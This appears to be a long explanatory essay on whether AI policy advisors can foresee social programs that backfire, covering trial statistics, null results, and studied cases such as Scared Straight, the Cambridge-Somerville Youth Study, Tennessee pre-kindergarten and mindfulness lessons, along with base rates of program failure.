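# Can AI be trusted to advise on social programs that may do harm?

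## What a policy advisor has to predict, and what a reversed effect is

In Camden, New Jersey, teams of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients who kept returning to hospital. The program earned its founder a MacArthur "genius grant" and spread to other cities with federal money. In *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?*, the economist Amy Finkelstein (2020) describes how she and other researchers randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care. Hospital use fell as much under usual care as it did in the program.

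Social programs, such as tutoring, job training, home visits and cash payments, are attempts to change how people fare. Officials and charities usually have to choose among them without a randomized trial, a study that assigns people or places to a program or a control group by chance. *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the economist Eva Vivalt's rough guess that only 1–2% of programs ever go through such a trial. An AI policy advisor is an AI system that someone asks which social program to adopt or what a program would do. It is usually a large language model, which is software that learns from a vast body of text to produce text of its own. Either answer rests on a prediction of how people would fare with the program and without it.

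### Measuring an effect

In an invented example, a city offers tutoring to children who did badly on a reading test. They average 80 points before the tutoring and 88 a year later. Some of that gain would have happened without the tutoring. The city picked these children for their low scores, and some of them had simply had a bad day, so the group would have done better on a second test anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The children also spent a year at school, which could have raised their scores too.

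To see what the tutors added, the city needs a control group of similar children who get no tutoring. Suppose it draws lots among 200 eligible children and tutors 100 of them. The tutored children rise from 80 to 88, and the other 100 rise from 80 to 86.5. The treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with a program and what it would have been without it, which the city estimates as 88 minus 86.5, or 1.5 points. Drawing lots makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including how keen their parents are. In Camden, the before-and-after change equivalent to the tutored children's 8-point rise was a drop of about 40% in hospital visits.

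Points on a reading test can't be compared directly with dollars of earnings or days off sick, so researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome, which measures how much the outcome typically varies. If reading scores have an SD of 15 points, the tutoring effect is 0.1 SD, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. An effect of that size is realistic. Vivalt told 80,000 Hours that the mean effect was about 0.1 SD across the pairs of programs and outcomes in international development that at least three papers had studied.

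The 1.5-point gap could also be due to chance in which children were assigned to tutoring. With 100 children in each group, random assignment would produce a gap of at least 1.5 points, in either direction, nearly half the time even if tutoring did nothing. That probability, about 0.48, is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which here would require a gap of about 4.2 points. The city therefore has a null result, an estimate that it cannot distinguish from no effect.

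The trial's data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 5.7, so they don't show that tutoring does nothing. If the true effect is 1.5 points, a trial of this size will reach significance only about one time in nine, and about one time in four the tutored children will score lower than the untutored children. Trials that do reach significance in the right direction will estimate the effect at 4.2 points or more, nearly three times the true effect. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD four times out of five, the city would need more than 3,000 children.

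Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant finding for evidence that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant finding make this mistake. Only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. The coding was strict, since a phrase such as "the groups were similar" counted as a misreading, but more than half of the articles explicitly claimed that there was no effect in the wider population. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for officials, warns against the same mistake. An AI that learns from such articles, or summarizes them for a minister, can easily repeat it.

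Showing that a program makes no meaningful difference takes a separate argument. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends, among other methods, the equivalence test, in which the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and checks whether the data exclude anything that large. The Camden trial partly meets this standard. About 62% of each group were back in hospital within 180 days, and the data were consistent with anything from a 6-point fall to a rise of nearly 8 points. That range excludes the reductions of 15% to 45% that trials of similar programs had found among Medicare patients, but not a small benefit or a small harm. A null result on one outcome also doesn't show that the program had no effect on others. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary page from a network that runs randomized trials, lists a later paper reporting that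 the Camden program improved the coordination of care.

### What "reversed" can mean

People call an effect reversed in at least four situations, and an advisor's chances of seeing them coming are very different.

The plainest reversed effect is a decrease in something a program was meant to increase, or an increase in something it was meant to decrease. Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, call this a "paradoxical" effect. Their example is Achievement for All, a British school improvement program whose trial showed worse reading progress. Another is Scared Straight, the first case in Wilson and Juarez's *Intuition is not evidence*, which sent teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime but made them more likely to offend. With a side effect, by contrast, the program achieves its aim but also damages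 another outcome. Critics of scripted teaching, for example, fear that it damages creativity.

An advisor could foresee some paradoxical effects. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) discuss a youth program that appeared to raise the teenage pregnancy rate it was supposed to cut, and they want evaluators to write down in advance how a program might do harm. They suggest thinking through how people will act within their constraints, comparing similar programs, and asking local people what could go wrong. A model that has read widely ought to be good at comparing programs, but it cannot replace the local people.

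This has two limits. First, listing possible harms is easy, but an official needs to know which ones are likely. A language model could fill in all eight domains of the checklist in *Development of an overarching framework* (Stratil, Biallas and colleagues, 2024), from health and human rights to the environment, for any program. Second, researchers seldom look for harm, and a model can't learn from reading studies about outcomes that nobody measured. When Oxman's team reviewed 35 quantitative reports on teaching the public to think critically about health, they found only one that had assessed a possible adverse effect.

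"Reversed" can also mean that a better study overturns an accepted finding, which changes what people believe about the program but not the program itself. Before the Camden trial, the published evidence on the program itself was a before-and-after comparison of spending for 36 participants. Even a randomized trial may be weaker evidence than it seems. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a randomized trial in economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating, meaning that a repeat of the same size would again be significant in the same direction. In experimental economics, where studies are smaller, the chance is 25%, and it reaches 80% only for p-values below 0.00006.

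These figures do not mean that most such findings are false. In experimental economics, a failed replication raises the probability that the true effect is close to zero only from 16% to 21%. Usually the first estimate was too big, as with the lucky tutoring trials. An advisor should be best at predicting this kind of reversal, because the warning signs (a small sample, no control group, a p-value just under the significance threshold) appear in the original paper. Using p-values alone, Vu and Faridani predicted actual replication results more accurately than prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome.

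Some programs help on average but harm some of the people in them. The tutoring effect of 1.5 points could be a gain of 1.5 points for every child, or it could equally be a gain of 3 points for 80 children and a loss of 4.5 for the other 20. The average would be the same in both cases, and the effect on each child can't be observed because no child is both tutored and untutored. In *Indirectly doing harm*, Christakis (2009) asks what follows for public health when one group benefits at another's expense. An advisor can foresee such harm only if someone has named the groups and earlier trials were large enough to report on them separately. The Camden trial, with 800 patients, was too small for this.

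Last, an early gain may turn into a later loss. Suppose the tutored children missed science lessons, lead by 1.5 points in reading at the end of the year, and trail in every subject three years later. "It worked" and "it did harm" are then both correct, at different dates. This is probably the hardest reversal to foresee, because an advisor that has only short studies has little basis for guessing what happens years later. It can at least say what date its prediction is for. Reviewers also have to choose a date. In a survey of American education trials that 80,000 Hours describes, the reviewers counted the longer-term result wherever a study had measured both.

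### Three ways an AI gives advice

The most familiar way for AI to advise on policy is to summarize studies. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, covers models that collect, interpret and synthesize documents and draft text. According to the guidelines, drafting is perhaps what the models do best. That should worry anyone who relies on the summary, because a draft can read just as well when the evidence behind it is a before-and-after comparison of 36 patients. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, go further and use models to turn reports in fields such as social care into recommendations. They find that the models can bring out the key issues and lessons, but this doesn't show whether following the recommendations would make anyone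 better off.

An AI can also forecast an effect directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gives models the plan that a trial's researchers filed before they knew the results, cuts off web access, and asks for a number. One question was how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the share of shop visitors who buy something. The model returns an average forecast and a range, which Vivalt converts to SD units and compares with the trial's results. Such a forecast is much easier to grade than a summary because the figure can turn out wrong, but an official who doubts it has no cited study to look up.

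The remaining way is to simulate the people affected. The model answers as a given person would after receiving, say, a vaccination reminder, then as a similar person who received none. The predicted effect is the difference between these answers across many synthetic participants. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests this approach on two field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Some models were used as released, and others had extra training on related trials, a pilot of the trial itself, or both. Simulation could show who responds and why, but models that get the main effects right may still exaggerate their size.

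### Trust as four tests

"Can it be trusted?" is too vague to test, but we can test four narrower questions. An advisor can pass some of these tests and fail others.

An advisor's forecasts should be accurate, but a small error alone does not show skill. Most effects are small, so a forecast of "no effect" is usually close. For the tutoring program, it misses by only 0.1 SD. Vivalt compares the models with two simple rules, always predicting zero and always predicting the average of the other papers. An advisor that cannot predict more accurately than these rules adds nothing.

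A policy advisor should be able to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Its ranges should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of results fall inside the ranges it says are 80% likely to contain them. The ranges should also be wider for programs that are harder to predict.

An advisor can be accurate on average and still fail to detect harm. Suppose 90 of 100 programs have an effect of +0.1 SD and the other 10 have an effect of −0.1 SD. An advisor that forecasts +0.1 SD for all of them has an average error of 0.02 SD and gets the direction right 90% of the time, but misses every harmful program. This is a practical concern, because Vivalt's sample contains relatively few negative results and relatively few forecasts of them. Models also sometimes reverse the direction of an effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on whether various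 policies had raised an outcome, lowered it or left it unchanged. When the models were wrong about an outcome that had risen, they answered that it had fallen 72% of the time. A fair test also has to count false alarms, because otherwise an advisor could pass by calling every program dangerous.

An AI's advice should be judged against the advice it would replace. If a program has been tested in a trial, the AI's forecast has to be compared with the trial's result. Most programs have not been tested this way, and Vivalt points out that an AI forecast then only has to improve on a human one. That standard may not be high, since Wilson and Juarez blame the failures they describe on well-meaning practitioners who relied on intuition and common sense. People and AI can also forecast together. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues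 (2026) let people and trained software agents bet in the same markets on whether published findings would replicate. The mixed markets did at least as well as markets of software agents alone in every field except marketing and education. Each of the six fields had only five studies, so the overall result and the exceptions are both weak evidence.

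## Controlled studies in which well-meant programs did harm

Descriptions of social programs nearly always give good reasons to expect a benefit, even for programs whose participants later did worse than a control group. Whether an AI policy advisor could have identified these programs in advance depends on how solid each finding of harm is and why the harm happened.

### Counselors for boys in Cambridge and Somerville

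In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to test whether a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of crime. Geoff Sayre-McCord, whose mother Joan McCord later directed the study, says in the interview transcript *When Helping Hurts* that Cabot was convinced mentoring worked but had no evidence for it.

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics and sorted them into 325 matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would join the program. Counselors visited him about twice a month for five and a half years on average, tutored him, took him on trips and advised his parents. The other boy received no special services. In 1942, the staff cut the study to 253 pairs, or 506 boys, because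 wartime rationing had left them short of gasoline.

For decades the program seemed to have made little difference. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) gives the results of each follow-up. By 1948, 96 of 325 program boys and 92 of 325 control boys had appeared in court. By 1956, among the 253 remaining pairs, 107 program boys and 95 control boys had been convicted of a serious crime. Either gap could easily be due to chance, and the people running the study thought the benefits would show as the boys matured.

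In the 1970s McCord traced about 95% of the men. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010), a lecture in her honor, summarizes her findings. Two-thirds of the program men said the program had helped them, some by keeping them out of trouble. But equal numbers in the two groups had been convicted of a crime, and among the men with a criminal record, 78% of the program men had committed at least two crimes, against 67% of the controls. Among the men who had died, the program men had died an average of six years younger than the controls. Program men also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29% of them had white-collar or professional jobs, against 43% of the controls.

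Each of these differences is weaker than it looks. McCord compared the groups on a long list of outcomes and found them almost the same on many, including the share who had died and the share treated for alcoholism. The six-year gap rests on about 24 deaths in each group. The comparison of repeat offenders leaves out every man without a record, so the coin toss no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. The figures on jobs and illness come from questionnaires that fewer than half of the men returned.

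The cut of 1942 is a more serious problem. According to Gottfredson, the staff dropped about 60 pairs because the program boy had few needs, without considering how his match was doing. That removed well-adjusted boys from the program group and ordinary ones from the control group, so the remaining program boys would do worse later in life than the control boys even if the counselors had no effect. After the cut, the control boys had a small advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics, though none of the differences was significant. Welsh and colleagues mention other grounds for dropping boys, such as the distance a counselor had to travel, so the size of this bias is unclear. The court records of 1948 avoid the problem because they cover all 325 pairs, and they show almost no difference between the groups.

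Welsh and colleagues followed the men again until the end of 2017, when 446 of the 506 had died. They found no significant difference in mortality and concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted. But their main comparison could hardly have shown a significant difference, because most men in both groups had died. In the 235 pairs with complete data, 220 program men and 210 controls had died, a ratio of 1.05. If every program man had died, the ratio would have been only 1.12. The timing of the deaths is more informative. Program men died at an 18% higher rate than controls, and the data were consistent with anything from 2% lower to 41% higher. That difference is not statistically significant, but the result does not rule out lasting harm.

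In a 2015 article for policymakers, Wilson and Juarez stated that boys in the program died five years sooner on average than boys in the control group. That sort of gap applied only to the few who had died by middle age. Among all the men who had died by 2017, the median age at death was 69 in the program group and 70 in the control group. An AI that has read the 2015 article but not the later follow-up will repeat the larger figure from a respectable source.

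### Scared Straight and other programs for teenagers in trouble

Scared Straight, the prison-visit program that Wilson and Juarez put first among their examples of failure, began in the 1970s at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey. Men serving life sentences told the visiting teenagers graphic stories of rape and murder in prison. A documentary about the program won an Academy Award, and the format spread to other countries. *Well-Meaning Programs Can Have Harmful Effects!* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Finckenauer, 2000) still found only nine randomized trials in the 33 years that such visits had been going on.

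The latest full review, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013), is still based on nine trials. Cochrane, which published one version of the review, says in its summary, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, that the trials took place in different parts of the United States and involved 946 teenagers, almost all of them boys. According to *Scared Straight programmes*, a page from the British research unit MMUPERU, the pooled results show that the visits raised the odds of offending by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. If 40 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, 52 or 53 would offend after one.

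Wilson and Juarez describe the harm differently, saying that teenagers were "13% more likely to commit crimes" in seven randomized studies. If this means 13 percentage points, it matches the pooled odds in the example above. If it means 13% of the original risk, the number of offenders in that example rises only from 40 to 45. An advisor that quotes such a figure should say which it means, because an official could reasonably read it either way.

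The trials averaged about 105 participants each, too few for any one of them to measure the effect precisely, and the review's search ended in December 2011. Even so, this harm is much better established than the one in Cambridge and Somerville, because the evidence comes from several randomized trials pooled together and concerns the outcome the program was meant to improve.

Gentler kinds of help have also done harm. In the 1970s a juvenile court randomly assigned young offenders to a volunteer who would befriend them, to group counseling, to tutoring, or to ordinary probation. According to the review *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (Weiss, Caron and colleagues, 2005), the tutored teenagers reported more offenses than those on ordinary probation, and those with a volunteer friend or in group counseling had more contact with the police. Three of the twelve comparisons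 were statistically significant, all showing harm. If the programs had no effect, only about one comparison in 40 should show significant harm. But teenagers who offend more usually also have more contact with the police, so these three results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

Gottfredson first saw a program do harm in PATHE, which ran in schools in Charleston, South Carolina, from 1980 to 1983. Each school had two specialists who counseled and tutored students with academic or behavioral problems. Researchers randomly assigned 1,161 students to this help or to a control group. Among twelfth graders, 76% of those who got help graduated, against 42% of the controls. But the students who got help also reported more drug use. In one school the gap in reported drug use was 0.52 standard deviations, and 30% of the helped students dropped out, against 17% of the controls.

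Drug use was the only one of seven measures of problem behavior on which the groups differed significantly overall. If the measures were independent and the program had no true effect, at least one would come out significant by chance about 30% of the time. Problem behavior was higher among the helped students in six of the seven schools, which makes chance a little less likely as the explanation. PATHE may have raised both graduation and drug use, so it is hard to give a single verdict on the program.

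The people closest to these programs did not notice any harm. In every PATHE school, at least 62% of teachers believed that the program had improved discipline. McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, reviewed five kinds of crime prevention program with harmful results and warned against evaluations that rely on participants' gratitude. She argued that only a control group can reveal harm, and that evaluators should measure many parts of people's lives. However, the more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely it is that one will look harmful by chance, as her own study illustrates. She also described editors who rejected reports of harm because they saw nothing constructive in them.

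A more recent example is the use of gang streetworkers, outreach workers who get to know gang members and try to steer them away from violence and toward jobs or services. They often have ties to the neighborhood. In Boston, evaluators compared gangs that had streetworkers with similar gangs that did not, before and after the program started. The workers carried out the program well, but shootings by and against the gangs they served rose relative to the comparison gangs.

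Because streetworkers were not assigned to the Boston gangs at random, managers may have sent them to gangs whose feuds were getting worse, where shootings would have risen anyway. Matching gangs on past violence cannot fully rule this out, because two gangs with the same history may differ in how violent they are about to become. Evaluations in other cities have had mixed results, and several showed worrying increases in violence. The Boston finding is a good reason to test streetworkers in a randomized trial, but it is not strong evidence that they cause shootings.

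### Pre-kindergarten and lessons in mental health

All of these programs selected young people who were in trouble or seemed likely to be, but programs for ordinary children can also turn out badly. Tennessee offers a year of public pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families, and supporters expected it to prepare them for school. Researchers from Vanderbilt University studied nearly 3,000 children who had applied to sites with more applicants than places, comparing those randomly chosen to get an offer with those who were not. The pre-kindergarten children were ahead at the end of the year, but the others caught up during kindergarten. From third grade on, the children who had been offered a place had lower test scores. The gap was widest in sixth grade, by which time they had also broken school rules more often.

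The early gains come from tests the researchers gave only to children whose parents had agreed, a minority of the sample, while the later losses come from state records on nearly everyone. Part of the apparent reversal could therefore reflect which families agreed. This doubt weakens the evidence for the early gains more than for the later losses. In the comparison group, some children were in Head Start, the federal preschool program, or in private centers, and many were at home, so the trial compares Tennessee's classrooms with that mixture of care.

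The MYRIAD trial in Britain tested mindfulness lessons, which had seemed an even safer choice because they are cheap and short and earlier, smaller studies had been encouraging. It randomly assigned more than 80 schools, with more than 8,000 pupils in early adolescence, either to teach mindfulness or to continue their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. A year later, the mindfulness lessons had not reduced the risk of depression or improved well-being, and pupils who already had more symptoms seemed to do slightly worse with them. In Australia, a study of more than 1,000 teenagers tested WISE Teens, eight weekly lessons in managing emotions. Those who had the lessons reported more anxiety and depression afterwards than those in ordinary classes.

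Most of the harm in the Australian study had faded six months later. The pupils also rated themselves, and lessons about feelings may make teenagers more willing to report distress without making them more distressed. The MYRIAD trial found no effect on its main outcomes, and its signs of harm come from secondary analyses of a kind that can produce chance findings. So the evidence that such lessons do little for the average pupil is much stronger than the evidence that they harm anyone.

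### Explanations of the harm

The most studied explanation is that troubled teenagers make each other worse. One boasts about stealing or taking drugs, the others laugh, and the approval encourages all of them. Psychologists call this deviancy training. McCord came to believe that it explained much of the harm in her study, even though the counselors mostly worked with one boy at a time. Almost half of the program boys had gone to summer camp, where they spent long hours together with little supervision. Boys who went once did no worse than their matches, but boys who went more than once were ten times as likely as their matches to have bad outcomes.

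The counselors chose who went to camp, however, and they may have chosen boys who were already doing badly. Weiss and colleagues add that high-risk boys were not the majority at these camps, and that McCord's "undesirable outcomes" included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which bad company is unlikely to cause. They also argue that if friends from camp had led the boys into crime, this should have been visible by 1948 or 1956, not only 30 years after the program ended.

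The Adolescent Transitions Program, a set of courses for families of high-risk teenagers, allows a somewhat better test because it varied who met in groups. In one version only the parents met, in another only the teenagers, and in a third both did. A year later, teachers reported significantly more problem behavior in the teenagers-only version than in the control groups, and possibly more in the combined version, but not in the parents-only version. This is what deviancy training predicts. But parents reported no such difference, and one of the control groups was not randomly assigned. Teenagers who had met in groups also said they smoked more, and breath tests showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

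Gottfredson and her students looked for deviancy training in an after-school program as it happened. They randomly assigned 447 middle-school students to the program or to a monthly recreational event, then recorded what happened in about 3,000 five-minute intervals of the program. When a student was defiant or behaved inappropriately, 55% to 57% of the other students' responses were approving during structured activities such as tutoring, compared with 69% to 76% during less structured ones such as recreation and snack time. Violence was also more common when there was less structure, though fights could have disrupted the structure rather than resulted from the lack of it. Deviancy training clearly occurs in such programs, but whether it does lasting damage is unclear, since the program had no significant effect on conduct overall.

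Weiss and colleagues found little evidence from group therapy that gathering troubled teenagers usually does harm. They reviewed 66 studies covering 115 treatments for aggression, delinquency and similar problems, and 17 of 18 statistical tests for harm from peer groups did not support the idea. Treatments with a peer group had an average benefit of 0.79 SD, against 0.68 SD for those without one. The estimated effect was negative for about 8% of the group treatments and 12% of the others.

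That is strong evidence against a general rule, but not against the narrower idea that unsupervised time is the problem. About 87% of the group treatments used behavioral methods such as social skills training, with a therapist in charge and a plan for each session. Summer camps and large recreational programs are very different. Weiss and colleagues also show that small studies with bad results seem to be missing from the published literature, which makes every kind of treatment look safer than it is.

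McCord had earlier considered several other explanations, including labeling, in which a boy who gets help comes to see himself as someone who needs it. Cabot had tried to prevent this by recruiting about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones, so that joining the program would not mark a boy as a delinquent. The boys might also have come to depend on their counselors, whom they lost when the program closed in 1945. But then the harm should have been greatest just after the program closed, and the 1948 follow-up found no significant harm.

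McCord also suggested that years of attention led the boys to expect more from life than it gave them. This was the only one of her original explanations for which she found some support, because program men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. But the support is thin, since the program men also had less prestigious jobs, which would be enough to make them dissatisfied whatever they had expected.

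A program can also do harm by replacing something better. This is a natural explanation for the harm in Tennessee, where a year in a public classroom replaced a year at home or in another preschool. It would also explain the results of the mindfulness lessons if the usual lessons they replaced were good. Testing this explanation requires knowing what the control group did during the same hours, and evaluators often don't know this. Gottfredson's team asked and learned that many of the students already had other organized activities after school, so the program changed their afternoons much less than its designers had assumed.

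None of these explanations covers all the cases. In the juvenile court experiment, tutoring and friendship with a volunteer did as badly as group counseling, although only the counseling brought offenders together. Boys who spent a few hours in a prison had no time to become dependent on anyone. For Scared Straight, Wilson and Juarez can only guess that the visits exposed teenagers to bad company, or that such extreme efforts to deter them suggested that crime must be attractive. An AI asked why these visits do harm should present such explanations as guesses, because the evidence of harm is far stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

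### Wrong theory or bad delivery

When a program fails, its supporters often say that the staff carried it out badly. Sometimes they are right. This matters to an official because a sound program with poor delivery needs better training and supervision, but if the theory behind the program is wrong, better delivery will not help and could even increase the harm.

Poor delivery could explain the juvenile court result. The volunteers attended two training meetings about the court and its services, then a monthly session. Weiss and colleagues find it unsurprising that people with so little preparation achieved nothing or made things worse. In the PATHE school with the worst results, the specialists could not state the principles their work was supposed to follow, and they saw each student only about eight times in a year. Eight sessions seem unlikely to have done much damage, but the theory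 is hard to blame because the staff were not following it.

The after-school program suggests the opposite. It included a well-known course on drugs and violence that relies on open discussion. The instructor who taught it most faithfully, and got on best with the students, also tended to smile or laugh at their stories about drugs. At his site, students came to see illegal and risky behavior as more common and acceptable than the control students did, by 0.30 SD. At the other sites the difference was close to zero. Gottfredson warns that this result comes from one instructor and may be due to chance. But she cites an evaluation of another course, Reconnecting Youth, in which the teachers who followed the program most closely also encouraged deviant attitudes most and had the worst results.

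Comparing sites in this way is a useful check on the theory behind a program. If the program works when staff deliver it well, the best-run sites should have the best results, so finding the worst results there is evidence against the theory. The check is imperfect because well-run and badly run sites differ in other ways too. It also requires data that an AI policy advisor will not have before a program starts. The program's description sets out what staff are supposed to do, but the advisor has to guess how much of it they will do.

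### What a reader could have foreseen

An AI that warns against Scared Straight today is probably repeating what it has read, so its warning is not evidence that it could have predicted the harm. The fair comparison is with a well-read person who saw only the program's description, before anyone knew the result.

A reader who knew the earlier research had the best chance of foreseeing harm in the case of the Boston streetworkers. Evaluations of similar programs before the 1970s had generally found that they increased delinquency, apparently because assigning a worker to a gang gave its members more reasons to meet and strengthened their sense of belonging. The reader could therefore have identified both the risk and its apparent cause decades before the Boston program, but would still have had to judge whether newer programs, which concentrate on stopping violence, had solved the problem.

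When prisoners at Rahway began Scared Straight, an informed reader had little basis for predicting its effects beyond the common sense that made it popular. By 1992, a large review of delinquency treatments, discussed by Weiss and colleagues, had found that programs meant to deter young people had a negative average effect. From then on, a reader who checked how comparable programs had done would have had reason to expect harm, even without knowing why it occurred.

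The other cases might suggest a rule against any program that brings troubled teenagers together, but that rule would predict harm poorly. It would have flagged PATHE, which taught high-risk students in small groups, and perhaps the summer camps. Among the treatments that Weiss and colleagues collected, however, it would have flagged about 61, of which only about five had negative estimates, and some of those five would be due to chance. The treatments it didn't flag had negative estimates more often. A narrower rule about unstructured time might do better, but it needs to be tested on new programs because researchers arrived at it partly by studying the ones it would now be used to predict.

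A careful reader could have predicted the null result for the mindfulness lessons. Most pupils in an ordinary class are not depressed, so a lesson for everyone can do little to improve the average, and encouraging results from small studies often shrink in large ones. It was harder to predict that some pupils would get worse, but a reader could at least have asked how the lessons might affect pupils who were already struggling.

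Almost no one would have predicted that the children in Tennessee's statewide preschool program would end up behind the comparison group. The best-known trials of preschool had found lasting benefits, and the first results from Tennessee were also good. A reader could have doubted that a statewide program would match small and expensive ones, and could have predicted that the early gains would fade, but nothing in the description of the program suggested that it would do harm.

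The Cambridge-Somerville program is harder to score because whether it did harm is still uncertain. Even now, most readers would expect some benefit from a program in which a trained counselor visits for years and helps the whole family. A forecast in 1939 that it would have no measurable effect on crime would have been right in 1948 and again in 1956. To allow for what McCord reported in the 1970s, the forecast's range would also have had to include harm.

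## Reviews that count how often programs fail or harm

The programs in the previous section are well known because they turned out badly, so they cannot show how often this happens. An advisor also needs a base rate, the share of comparable programs that have no effect or do harm. In the two largest counts described below, about 3% of results show statistically significant harm and well over half show no significant effect. The true share of harmful programs is probably well above 3%, because most trials are too small to detect the harm that occurs.

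### Harm in crime prevention

The most direct count covers crime prevention programs aimed at individuals, from parent training to drug treatment in prison. It draws on 15 systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study that meets fixed criteria. These reviews covered 574 studies with a control or comparison group, which reported 645 separate effects on crime. Of these effects, 36% were significantly beneficial, 60.6% were null, and 3.4% (22 effects) were significantly harmful.

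The harm was concentrated in a few kinds of program. Two of seven Scared Straight trials found significant harm, and the results of the other five also leaned toward harm. Two of ten "second responder" programs, in which police and social services follow up on reports of family abuse, also showed significant harm, as did five of 32 boot camps (16%), which put offenders through military-style discipline and exercise. By contrast, 53 studies of anti-bullying programs produced one harmful result, and seven of the 15 reviews, including those on mentoring and early parent training, contained none. An advisor that quoted 3.4% as the risk for a new boot camp would greatly understate it.

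Some of the 22 harmful results are probably due to chance, which would produce about 16 if none of the programs had any effect. But many of the programs clearly reduced crime, and a program that works will rarely look harmful by accident, so chance is unlikely to explain all 22. Chance is an especially poor explanation for the boot camp results, because it would produce fewer than one harmful result in 32. A better explanation is that some control groups got drug counseling and basic education while the teenagers in boot camp did physical training. Drug courts, which steer offenders into treatment, also had five harmful results, but a review of 154 drug court studies found that they cut reoffending by 12% on average. A few harmful results among that many studies are weak evidence about drug courts in general.

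A program with a harmful result may also not be harmful overall, since ten of the 22 studies reported good or null results on other outcomes. But the count misses some harm, because it leaves out harmful effects on outcomes other than crime and harm that had faded by the last follow-up. It also omits the Cambridge-Somerville study and the Adolescent Transitions Program, which none of the 15 reviews included.

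### The iron law and the 75% estimate

The sociologist Rossi (1987) made the best-known statement about failure in social policy in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*. His iron law holds that the expected value of any assessment of a large social program's net impact is zero. Taken literally, this means that if programs' effects differ at all, the benefits of some must be offset by harm from others.

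Rossi's milder claim was that the best first guess about any large program is that it does nothing. He mentioned only a few evaluations that found effects in the wrong direction. He applied the law to programs that established agencies run across a region or a country, not to small demonstrations. He also called the iron in his law "somewhat spongy", and his exceptions included old-age pensions with Medicare, family planning clinics, and psychotherapy, which left patients about a third of a standard deviation better off than control groups.

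Rossi thought his "stainless steel law" would hold up better. Under this law, the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect. With a weak design, evaluators can credit the program with improvement that would have happened anyway. An advisor should therefore expect less from a program when the studies behind it are weak, even if they report large benefits.

In 2008 David Anderson, then at the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, estimated that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated programs have small or no effects, or in some cases negative ones. His estimate is often cited alongside the iron law, and he later told 80,000 Hours that the share might be even higher. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website by a team at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, reports weak or no positive effects for close to 90% of 90 education programs that the US government tested,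 and for about 75% of employment and training programs. These counts do not independently confirm Anderson's estimate, because he had moved to the same foundation and the education count came from his former organization.

The 75% figure combines programs with a small benefit, programs with no effect and programs that do harm. Anderson counted a program as working only if a well-run trial found sizable, lasting effects on an important outcome. The share that works is very different under other definitions. In the development trials that Vivalt analyzed for 80,000 Hours, 60–70% of individual results were not statistically significant. When she pooled the trials of each type of program, 70–80% of the types had a significant benefit on at least one outcome. That figure is generous, because a type can qualify through a single chance result. An AI policy advisor that says "most programs don't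 work" should explain what it means by "work" and make clear to officials that it doesn't mean "most programs do harm".

Failure rates are also high in business and medicine. Straight Talk on Evidence cites a report that 80–90% of about 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect. It also says that in medicine, later and better trials overturn 50–80% of the positive results from initial studies.

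### What large education trials can detect

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 randomized trials of education programs with 1.2 million students. The results are unusually clean because the two funders, the Education Endowment Foundation in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the United States, published all of them, good or bad. The average effect was 0.06 SD. Programs had a significant benefit in 23% of the trials and did significant harm in four (3%). About a third of the estimates were zero or negative.

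The trials had little statistical power. On average, they had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the average among these programs, and only nine of the 141 reached the usual target of 80%. Trials with thousands of students can still be imprecise because they usually assign whole schools or classes, and students in the same school resemble each other.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also compared how well two hypotheses predicted each trial's data. One was that the program had no effect, and the other was that it had a benefit, probably small and rarely above 0.4 SD. In 40% of the trials, the data did not clearly favor either. A response from the English funder, Nevill's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, explains that such a trial cannot show conclusively whether the program works. In another 38%, the data favored no effect. But neither hypothesis allowed for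 harm, so a trial in which the students did worse would normally count as evidence of no effect.

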